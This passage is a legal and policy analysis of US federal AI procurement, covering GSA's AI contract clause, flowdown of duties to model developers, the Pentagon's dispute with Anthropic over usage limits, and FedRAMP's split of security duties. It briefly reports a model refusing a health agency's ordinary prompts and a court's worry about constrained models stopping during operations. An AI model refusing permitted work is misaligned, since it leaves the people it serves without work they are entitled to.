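Each version also set a different standard for the prime contractor. The March version made the contractor responsible for whether its suppliers complied. The June version required it to exercise due diligence over the model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers, a duty to investigate that it can meet even if a supplier later misbehaves. The law firm PilieroMazza describes two safe harbours for prime contractors in the June draft, flowing the clause down or getting an attestation from the supplier.

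The final clause requires "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when choosing and overseeing subcontractors. Will describes this as stricter than the June standard, which is fair as far as the vetting itself is concerned. American courts disagree about what "best efforts" means, but many treat it as at least as demanding as "reasonable efforts." GSA's drafters probably intended a difference, because they used "reasonable efforts" elsewhere in the same clause, such as in the requirement on giving the agency access to a successor model.

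Yet the new wording may be easier to satisfy when a supplier refuses to cooperate. A contractor that never gets the information has failed to conduct due diligence, but it can still show that it used best efforts by pointing to unanswered letters. The duty also covers fewer firms, since it now concerns only subcontractors, and a firm that handles no Government Data doesn't count as a subcontractor.

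A prime contractor can show compliance through flowdowns, attestations from subcontractors and records of its due diligence. A careful contractor would keep all three because they document different things, although none of them shows that the supplier did what it promised. A flowdown proves that the supplier made the promise, and an attestation is the supplier's own statement that it has kept it. The due-diligence records show what the contractor asked, what it received and why it found the answers good enough.

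For the caseworkers' assistant in the running example, the integrator would seek a flowdown and an attestation from the cloud host, which processes the case files. If the host offered only its standard terms, the integrator would need to record its attempts to get better ones and why it went ahead. The clause would not require it to ask the developer for anything.

### The three versions on each supply route

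The table assumes that the clause applies to the purchase and that the developer of a cloud-hosted model receives no Government Data.

| Supply route | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | The developer signs the clause as prime contractor | The same | The same |
| Order-taking reseller | The reseller answers for the developer | The reseller passes down the clauses for each role the developer fills | The reseller passes the clause down, because the developer runs the model and handles the data |
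| Cloud-hosted model | The host answers for the developer, which licenses an AI system | The host passes down the developer clause | The clause does not reach the developer |
| Integrator's application | The integrator answers for both host and developer | The integrator passes down the operator clause to the host and the developer clause to the developer | The clause reaches the host but not the developer |

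Buying through a reseller that only takes orders is one of the better ways to bind the developer. The reseller adds almost nothing to the product, but the developer runs the service itself, so the final clause applies to the developer. A large integrator that builds on a cloud-hosted model has no duty to bring the developer under the clause, even if the integrator knows the agency's needs well.

### A developer that never touches Government Data

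The last two rows depend on the inference that the final clause does not bind a developer if its weights run on a cloud host's servers and it never handles Government Data. The clause's definition of a subcontractor directly supports this. The developer arguably supplies the host in connection with the contract, but it does not process, transmit or handle the data, so it is not a subcontractor, and flowdown applies only to subcontractors.

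The list of relevant work includes AI design and AI development because many developers also run their own models, as in a direct or reseller sale, and the words apply to them. A contracting officer could argue that the list also shows GSA meant to cover developers whose models run on someone else's servers, but it doesn't have to be read that way. The officer might also argue that a developer "handles" data through its model wherever the model runs. That stretches the word a long way, because the host operates the servers, and a firm doesn't ordinarily handle a document just because someone else reads it with the firm's software.

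The reasoning is sound, but its factual premise may be false. A host might forward suspicious prompts to the developer for review. The developer's engineers might read an agency's failed requests while fixing a fault, or the developer might fine-tune the model on the agency's files. In each case the developer would be handling Government Data, and the prime contractor would owe the agency a flowdown. The integrator may not know about these arrangements, because they are in the host's agreement with the developer.

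Billing records are a harder case because they show how the government uses a model, rather than what it types in, and all three versions had to deal with such information. The March draft excluded technical records such as token counts from the protected outputs, but only if they contained no "government usage context". The June draft did not define that phrase, even though, as Lawfare explained, it helped determine where the data protections began. The final clause defines it as one or more records that exist because the government used the model under the contract. The records must also reveal how the government works, or reasonably support a material inference about such things as its nonpublic workloads and priorities. Jessica Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the definition "helps clarify the line".

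In the running example, the host pays the developer a share of its usage fees and presumably sends a statement with each payment. A monthly total for all customers would reveal nothing about the benefits agency. An hourly breakdown by customer might show when the agency was handling a surge of disputed claims, and a lawyer could then argue that the developer was receiving Government Data. It would be odd for the developer's duties to depend on how detailed a royalty statement is, and a developer could avoid them by asking for less detail.

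### Terms that contractors cannot impose

Industry objected mainly that the first two drafts would make contractors "flow up" terms to developers far larger than themselves. BSA, the software trade association that used the phrase, commented that firms delivering a finished service would probably be unable to comply, and asked GSA to exempt them unless they built and ran custom models for the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued on behalf of firms that sell through GSA contracts that a contractor can answer only for what it controls. Crowell & Moring advised contractors to check whether their existing agreements allowed the flowdown or would need renegotiation.

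These groups were protecting their members, but the point about bargaining power is hard to dismiss, since the developer and host write the terms for access to a frontier model. A mandatory flowdown may give the integrator slightly more bargaining power, because it can tell them that the government requires the clause. That helps most if every federal buyer asks for the same clause, because a developer can turn down one small customer more easily than the whole federal market.

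GSA accepted part of the complaint. It replaced strict responsibility with best efforts and allowed for model retirements that a third party controls. According to Zava, a contractor must then pass on the third party's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model once it is available. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that the final version had many improvements but could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

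### The open-weight problem

The June draft's definition of a developer included any firm that "makes available" a foundational model, which seemed to cover firms that publish weights for anyone to download. An integrator could download such a model without dealing with the publisher. It would then have to include a flowdown clause in its agreement with the publisher, even though the two had no agreement.

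PSC (2026), the trade association for government services contractors, called the flowdown obligations for open-weight developers unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to leave these developers out of the role definitions if they hosted no services. Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the draft could exclude open-source AI. Alston & Bird lists flowdown for open-source models among the six main topics at GSA's public listening session in July.

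The data trigger solves this problem almost completely. A publisher that has released its weights and runs no service handles no Government Data, so its signature isn't needed. The lack of an exemption for open-weight models matters less because the foreign-control terms apply to the firm that hosts the model, not to its publisher. The host may have trouble answering questions about the model's origins, but it has an agreement that can include the clause.

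### Data duties and developer duties

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, argued for the final approach in a comment to GSA that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia had an obvious interest in that rule because it publishes open-weight models, but the rule is a good one for a data clause. Only a firm that has the agency's prompts can train on them, mix them with other customers' files or fail to delete them. Binding a developer that never receives them would add paperwork without protecting the data.

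The argument does not apply to safety. A developer tests a model and decides whether to hold it back before receiving any agency's data, so a duty tied to that data cannot cover those steps. For safety, the relevant fact is that the developer controls the model, whoever runs the servers.

GSA's clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it answers factual questions objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. An integrator using a closed-weight model can only configure it. The contractor must also tell the agency within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, but it may learn of such a change only if the developer chooses to announce it. Where a host runs the model, the clause leaves these duties with the integrator and gives it no term to pass on to the developer, the only firm that could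 perform them.

BSA's comments unintentionally support the same conclusion. BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to developers, and in doing so accepted that firms further along the chain would struggle to comply. BSA also wanted GSA to end mandatory flowdown, but a drafter can accept the point about compliance without doing that.

A safety clause that applied to developers as such would bring back some of the June draft's problems. The classification problem would shrink because the clause would need only one role, and it is usually easy to tell which firm trained a model. The bargaining problem would remain in full, since developers might refuse the clause or sell to agencies only directly, and small integrators would suffer first. An agency would have to decide whether the developer's promise was worth having fewer options.

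### An illustrative clause with a safety trigger

The following clause is an illustration, not agency text. It applies to the developer because of what the developer does rather than what data it receives.

> (a) Definitions. "Covered Model" means a general-purpose AI model, including any replacement, that produces output for the Government under this contract. "Model Developer" means the firm that trained the Covered Model, whether or not that firm handles Government Data. "Subcontract" includes any licence, hosting or distribution agreement through which the Covered Model reaches the Contractor, even if it also serves other customers.
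>
> (b) Trigger. This clause applies whenever the Contractor supplies a Covered Model or a product that depends on one.
>
> (c) Model Developer's duties. The Model Developer must (1) before releasing each version, test it for the dangerous capabilities named in the Model Developer's published safety framework; (2) follow the framework in force on the date of award, or a stricter one; and (3) report serious safety incidents to the Contracting Officer.
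>
> (d) Contractor's duties. Before supplying a version, the Contractor must give the Contracting Officer the Model Developer's signed promise to perform paragraph (c). The promise must state that the Government may enforce it directly. A Contractor that has done this is not liable for a Model Developer's breach that it did not know about.
>
> (e) Published weights. If the Model Developer has published the weights and has no agreement with any firm in the supply chain, paragraphs (c), (d) and (f) do not apply. The Contractor must instead deliver safety test results for the version supplied, from the Model Developer's publications or from an independent tester.
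>
> (f) Flowdown. The Contractor must include this clause in its Subcontract for the Covered Model and require each lower-tier firm to do the same, down to the Model Developer.
>
> (g) Protected information. This clause does not require any firm to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets.

Paragraph (a) includes its own definition of "subcontract" so that a host cannot argue that its standing licence falls outside the term. The direct promise in paragraph (d) addresses privity, since the agency would not have to rely on the integrator and then the host to complain on its behalf. The limit on the contractor's liability addresses the objection about control, and paragraph (g) uses a protection that GSA added to its June draft.

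Paragraph (c) is the weakest part because it holds the developer to its own framework, which may be vague or may omit a danger that worries the agency. A clause that listed the tests would be stronger, but it would go out of date quickly, and developers would be slower to sign it. The phrase "serious safety incidents" would also need a definition and a deadline before anyone could use the clause.

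### The legal authority for such a clause

GSA's data clause is a class deviation, and a safety clause could take the same form. Under the July version of the governing memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's senior procurement executive signs each deviation. GSA's contracting officers may use the new text at once and must use it from the effective date, which was 19 October for the AI clause. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulation through formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment.

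This makes a deviation quick to adopt and to withdraw. GSA went from a second draft to a binding clause in about four months, and it chose to take public comments on both drafts first. A later procurement executive could withdraw the clause without a rulemaking, so a developer might reasonably wait to see whether it lasts before changing its licences with every host.

The memo covers only GSA's own supplement, the GSAR, so a deviation from FAR 44.402(b), which limits flowdown to commercial suppliers, would need separate authority. GSA's deviation for FAR Part 12 cites executive orders, an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum and the FAR's own provisions on deviations as its authority. A defence agency would also have to meet the stricter limits in section 3459, which an ordinary deviation cannot waive because they are in a statute.

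Finding a policy basis would be harder. Under the executive order behind GSA's rewrite, agencies must minimise rules that are "not based in statute or executive order, essential to sound procurement" or in line with the new model text for the FAR. GSA could connect its AI clause to existing instructions, including a 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI and an OMB memorandum on buying AI, both cited in the March draft. No comparable instruction tells agencies to require frontier-safety testing. The June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary framework, so it gives little support to a mandatory clause. An agency could argue that evidence of testing is essential to sound procurement, but a new executive order or OMB memorandum would be a much safer basis.

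The GSAR also bars GSA from requiring a certification from a bidder or contractor unless 41 U.S.C. § 1304 allows it. The illustration therefore uses a promise about future conduct rather than a certification that the developer has already complied. An agency that wanted a certification, which brings greater legal exposure if it is false, would first have to meet the conditions in section 1304.

Under GSA's rules, a contracting officer may add the clause to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return. The integrator in the running example could ask for a higher price or more time, and it might need both to reopen its terms with the host. An agency would spend less by putting the clause in the solicitation, while integrators are still competing for the work and can choose a model whose developer will sign.

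## Settling conflicts between the developer's usage policy and the government contract

The developer's terms, which usually include its usage policy, pass through the supply chain to the agency. The policy can limit an agency that has never signed anything with the developer, and it can contradict the agency's contract with its prime contractor. If the policy and the government's terms are part of the same contract, an order-of-precedence rule decides which prevails. The conflict is often harder to settle when an agency buys through a cloud host or an integrator, because the two sets of terms are in separate contracts between different parties and no rule ranks them.

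The Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over a usage policy in 2026. Their dispute is the best public evidence of how far a developer's limits still apply after its model passes to others, and of how the government can pressure a developer without a flowdown clause.

### How a usage policy reaches an agency

The developer of a cloud-hosted model may license it directly to the host's customer, who accepts the licence by switching the model on or using it. Or the host may sell the model as its own service and repeat the developer's restrictions in its acceptable-use terms.

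The large cloud providers have used both methods. Amazon has treated outside developers' models on Bedrock as third-party content, so a customer who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's licence and usage policy as well as Amazon's service terms. Google has handled partner models similarly, while its own Gemini models come under Google's terms. Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models on Azure as a Microsoft service with a Microsoft code of conduct, and has offered some other models under their developers' terms. Hosts revise these terms often, so a contracting officer should keep a copy of the version in force when the agency places its order.

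A direct licence creates a contract between the developer and whoever holds the cloud account, but the developer writes it mainly to protect itself. The account holder promises to follow the usage policy, while the developer does not normally promise to test for dangerous capabilities. If the account holder is an integrator, it must also pass the policy's limits on to the agency's staff, who may never see the policy.

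Developers sometimes relax their policies for government. Anthropic said in 2024 that it could make exceptions for selected agencies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a later arrangement. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The partners agreed to a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

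An agency that does not get the government version can run into limits meant for the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. An order-of-precedence rule could not have fixed it, because a model's refusals come from its training and filters and take effect regardless of the contract's terms.

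### Which text prevails within one contract

The government normally accepts a commercial software vendor's standard licence if it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Some common terms fail that test. Under FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial purchases, a promise to indemnify a vendor does not bind the government if it would breach the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. This applies even if an employee has clicked "I agree" to the licence.

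GSA's own version of the clause, as adopted in 2018, goes further. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the licence must keep providing the service while it pursues its complaint as a contract dispute. It also needs the government's agreement to make material changes to its terms after the contract is awarded.

None of these rules removes an ordinary limit on use. A ban on using a model for surveillance costs the government no money and conflicts with no federal law, so it still applies if the licence is part of the contract. If the contract documents conflict, their ranking decides which one prevails. In its long-standing form, FAR 52.212-4 puts the schedule of supplies and services first, software licences in the middle and the specification last. An agency that needs a particular use should therefore describe it in the schedule, because the usage policy would override the same sentence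 in the specification. Officers should check the wording in their own contract, since GSA uses a variant and the government has been rewriting these clauses.

GSA's AI clause has its own precedence rule, which puts the clause above conflicting commercial terms. The rule helps only on subjects the clause covers, which include training on government data but not release testing.

Contracts outside the FAR have no default ranking. Tillipman notes that much of the reporting describes the Pentagon's AI deals as Other Transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract that neither the FAR nor the Contract Disputes Act covers. The parties have to negotiate their own rules on disputes, termination and remedies.

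Even a well-drafted precedence rule binds only the parties to the contract. Suppose the benefits agency in the running example decides to let its assistant send decision letters without a caseworker's check, while the developer's usage policy requires human review of such decisions. If the task order ranks above the policy, the agency wins its dispute with the integrator. But the host never signed the task order and can suspend the integrator's account for breaking the policy, so the integrator would have to break one contract or the other. GSA's rule against suspension may not help, because the host sold its service to the integrator on commercial terms.

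### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

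Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons in emails to the department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous lethal operations reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

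The Pentagon held that the law and accountable officials should set the limits on military operations, and that a vendor should have no veto. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Tillipman reports that he gave the department 180 days to do this and also told it to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

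The department also had a practical worry that a commander could hardly rely on a tool that might need a phone call in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, said there was no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

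On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as dangerous to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

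Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After a public backlash, it added a term that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman points out that, because of the word "intentionally", this term may not cover information about Americans that the system produces incidentally. She sees interpretation as the main difference from Anthropic's approach. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans it could enforce, whereas under OpenAI's terms the government interprets the laws that set the limits.

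### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws on 3 March, and the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the first law. The federal appeals court in Washington, which alone hears challenges under the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, news reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model. In May, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight other firms for classified networks.

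In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
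| Can openly insisting on use limits count as a risk? | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, and the developer needs no hostile motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, since an American company fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government first warned of a shutdown during an operation, then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a doctored update. It also conceded that, apart from trust, Claude was no riskier than any other "black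 box" model.

The appeals court focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing government users' tasks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That risk is a sound reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar Anthropic from subcontracts, given that the company had offered to help with its own replacement.

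Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, which she thought Congress had aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but her warning matters to any developer with a usage policy.

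On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

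The appeals court's ruling covers the Pentagon's supply chain and leaves civilian agencies free to buy Claude. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform, on 27 February, the day of the president's order. On 27 October, it announced the new discounted agreement with Anthropic under its OneGov programme. The terms FedScoop reports concern price, so an agency still has to read the order it places to find out which usage policy applies.

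### "Any lawful Government purpose" in GSA's drafts

GSA had tried to extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchasing. The first draft of its AI clause, released a week after the president's order, would have required contractors to license AI systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". Tillipman notes that it would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of a contractor or service provider.

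In a direct sale, this licence would have settled the conflict in the government's favour, because the developer would have given up its own usage limits. It would have worked badly in sales through resellers and integrators. An integrator cannot grant wider rights than it holds, so one that had accepted a developer's ban on surveillance could not permit an agency to use the model for it. The integrator would have to breach either the developer's licence, by letting the agency use the model as promised, or the GSA contract, by not doing so.

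The ban on refusals had the same weakness, since an integrator cannot retrain a closed-weight model. A civilian agency may also need the refusals a developer builds into its model. If staff at a benefits agency use a general-purpose chatbot, the agency probably wants it to refuse requests for malware, even though government security teams can have lawful reasons to make some of those requests.

GSA removed the licence from the June draft. Without it, a usage limit in a licence the agency has accepted can stand unless a higher-ranking contract term overrides it. GSA's revision did not change the Pentagon's separate "any lawful use" policy. A developer may therefore keep its ordinary policy for a civilian agency but have to give it up for a defence customer using the same model.

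### Whether the limits held on each route

Anthropic's two limits reached the Pentagon through other firms, at least on paper, because the department's platform partners had accepted them. Michael relied on the same terms in his memorandum, where he complained that Anthropic had questioned a military use of Claude that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" of its contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor. That complaint makes sense only if the terms affected what the department could do.

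That incident also shows how little a developer can do with such terms. An Anthropic executive had raised the use with a software vendor that supported military operations. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop it, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. The usage policy was purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

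There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. The Washington Post reported that Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. That would not in itself break a ban on lethal autonomous warfare if people decided whether to strike. But outsiders cannot check how much those people relied on the model, and Anthropic could not have checked from its own systems either.

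Limits trained into a model move with its weights to a cloud host or a classified network. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Filters are less durable, because a developer can use them to block requests while it runs the service but may lose that control when someone else runs the model. Claude Gov's filter only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and it could not block anything. OpenAI says that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only and that it keeps control of its safeguards. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if those safeguards blocked a lawful use, and the published parts of the agreement do not settle this.

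A developer's bargaining power makes it hard to pass safety conditions down to it, but also helps it impose usage limits, because an integrator that wants a popular model has to accept the developer's policy.

### Pressure without a flowdown clause

The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic's business throughout the supply chain without requiring anyone to pass down a clause. Section 4713 allows an agency head to bar a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence firms.

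Civilian agencies and private firms also reacted. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

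The government has since written this kind of pressure into policy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman notes that this includes contracts on which such firms are subcontractors.

The government can exclude a developer on all four supply routes because it directs the exclusion at the buyers and does not need the developer's signature. An agency could in theory exclude developers that refuse safety testing, but section 4713 would be a poor basis for doing so. The agency head must find a supply-chain risk and conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Even on the appeals court's broad reading, the risk must involve someone manipulating a product or its operation, and a developer that declines to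 run a test has not obviously done that.

Exclusion also takes away a developer's sales more reliably than it changes the developer's behavior. Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's term, despite the threat of losing billions of dollars. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment might publish fewer usage limits, which would leave an agency with fewer commitments to enforce through a safety condition.

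### Adding a precedence rule to a safety clause

A safety condition can conflict with other terms of the same government contract. For example, an agency might require a developer to follow the developer's own published safety framework and also to supply the model for any lawful use. If the framework commits the developer to blocking help with biological weapons, and a biodefence laboratory has a lawful reason to want the block removed, the developer could not satisfy both terms.

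The illustrative safety clause in the previous section could deal with this, and with conflicts over the usage policy, in a further paragraph. Again, this is not agency text:

> (h) Precedence. This clause prevails over any conflicting term in a Subcontract or usage policy for the Covered Model. Before award, the Contractor must give the Contracting Officer the usage policy that will apply to the Government. A later change to that policy does not restrict a use listed in the schedule unless the Contracting Officer agrees in writing. Nothing in this contract requires the Model Developer to remove a safeguard that its published safety framework required on the date of award.

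The paragraph would do little if it appeared only in the task order, so the flowdown in paragraph (f) would also put it in the integrator's agreement with the host and the host's licence from the developer. The host and the developer would still have to sign. If they refuse, the agency at least learns before award which uses the policy forbids, and can choose another model or change its plans.

The last sentence protects only the safeguards that existed at award. This stops a developer from later adding an unrelated restriction to its framework and calling it a safety measure. But a developer that discovers a new danger during the contract might need the agency's consent before blocking a listed use. An agency could accept temporary blocks in an emergency, with prompt notice and a deadline for agreeing on a permanent change. The biodefence laboratory would need a negotiated exception for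 named users and tasks, much as Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed intelligence work that its commercial policy did not.

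## Dividing safety duties among developer, cloud host, integrator and agency

Even if every firm in the supply chain signed a safety clause, the parties would still have to agree on who does what. According to Alston & Bird, GSA officials said at the July 2026 listening session that defining who is responsible for each obligation was the central challenge in writing their own AI clause. The shared-responsibility approach used in cloud security works for some parts of a safety condition, such as controlling who can log in, but not for the model's behaviour, because the federal cloud security scheme does not assess it.

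### How agencies inherit security controls

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. According to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, it has worked since 2011 with agencies and outside assessors to compare these services against a common set of security controls, which are specific protections such as encrypting stored files. The cloud provider hires an independent assessor to test its controls, and FedRAMP then grants a certification, which older documents call an authorisation. Each agency reads the results and decides for itself whether to put its system into operation.

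FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* requires an agency's security plan to show, for each control its system needs, whether the agency implements the control or inherits it from the provider. For example, an agency inherits the locks on the data-centre doors from the provider that runs the building. If both have a part in a control, the provider must document both parts, and the assessor tests the provider's part. The agency must implement, document and test any control for which it is responsible.

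Providers set out this division in a customer responsibility matrix. In Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet*, which covers an online mapping service, the rows on login credentials make an agency customer responsible for managing its own users. If staff sign in through the agency's own identity system, the agency is also responsible for the strength of their passwords.

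A firm that builds its product on another company's cloud can also inherit controls, which FedRAMP tells it to mark "Inherited" in its own plan. The integrator in the running example could therefore rely on the host to protect the host's servers, and the benefits agency could rely on both firms.

FedRAMP has little power over the providers. It signs no contracts with them and can only ask them to correct a fault and threaten to revoke their certification if they refuse. It also does not decide whether a service is "secure enough" for a particular agency. But agencies may add requirements in their own contracts, such as monthly rather than quarterly security reports, as long as these do not stop the provider from following FedRAMP's rules. An agency could also use its contract to ask a host for the developer's safety test results.

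### What a certification covers in an AI service

The certification applies to the service that runs the model. Microsoft, for instance, says its Azure OpenAI Service is approved at FedRAMP High, the strictest level, within its government cloud. An agency can tell from this that the service met that level's security requirements, but not which requests OpenAI's models will refuse.

FedRAMP's own rules for AI services confirm this. When FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chat assistants for federal workers, it set five criteria:

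- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- separation and protection of customers' data
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- availability on GSA's Schedule
- readiness for a faster form of authorisation within two months

None concerns the model's behaviour or the developer's tests. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

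An earlier set of priority rules asked for model cards, which are developers' summaries of their models. But FedRAMP said it wanted to check that the product was of the advertised type, "not to assess the performance of the AI capability", as quoted in Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024). The draft of those rules, FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, left wider evaluation to the agencies. A model that readily helps to write malware could therefore run in the same certified service as one that refuses.

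Adding model behaviour to FedRAMP's list of controls would solve only part of the problem. The integrator can change how a model behaves through its instructions, filters or fine-tuning, but it cannot change the physical security of the data centre. FedRAMP already has a rule that might help. When a customer can inherit a control only in a specific use case, the provider must describe that use case and the assessor must confirm that the inheritance is valid. A developer could likewise state that its safety results hold only with certain filters switched on and no further training. But someone outside the developer would have to confirm that, and FedRAMP does not require its assessors to do so.

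### A responsibility table for a safety condition

The table covers a closed-weight model that a cloud host runs inside an integrator's application. "Evidence only" means the firm cannot do the work itself and can at most pass on proof that someone else did.

| Duty | Developer | Cloud host | Integrator | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Does the tests | Evidence only | Evidence only | Asks for evidence before award |
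| Refusal training | Does the training | Evidence only | Evidence only, though its fine-tuning can weaken the result | Reports refusals that block lawful work |
| Input and output filters | May supply filters with the model | Runs filters and decides which ones customers may switch off | Chooses settings and adds its own filters | Approves the settings |
| System instructions | Publishes advice on writing them | May add its own | Writes them | Approves them |
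| Access control | Protects its own copies of the weights | Secures the servers and supplies account tools | Sets permissions in the application | Decides which staff have access |
| Logging | Sees only what the host sends | Records calls to the model | Records prompts, answers and actions | Decides what to keep and reviews it |
| Retesting after a change | Tests new versions of the model | Tests its own filters | Tests the whole application | Can run its own tests |
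| Withdrawal of a bad version | Warns hosts and stops supplying it | Takes it offline | Switches to another version | Suspends its own use |

Developers usually do the work in the first two rows for their own reasons, but they have no obligation to the agency unless they have signed an agreement. The integrator is responsible for system instructions because it writes them, and FedRAMP already divides most access control duties. No party is responsible for the other four rows by default.

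Filters fail because several firms can act and each may assume another has done so. An integrator might switch off the host's violence filter because it blocks case files about domestic abuse, and rely on the model's own refusals instead. But the developer may have tested the model with a filter in place. Caseworkers would then be using a combination that no one has tested, even though no firm has broken a promise.

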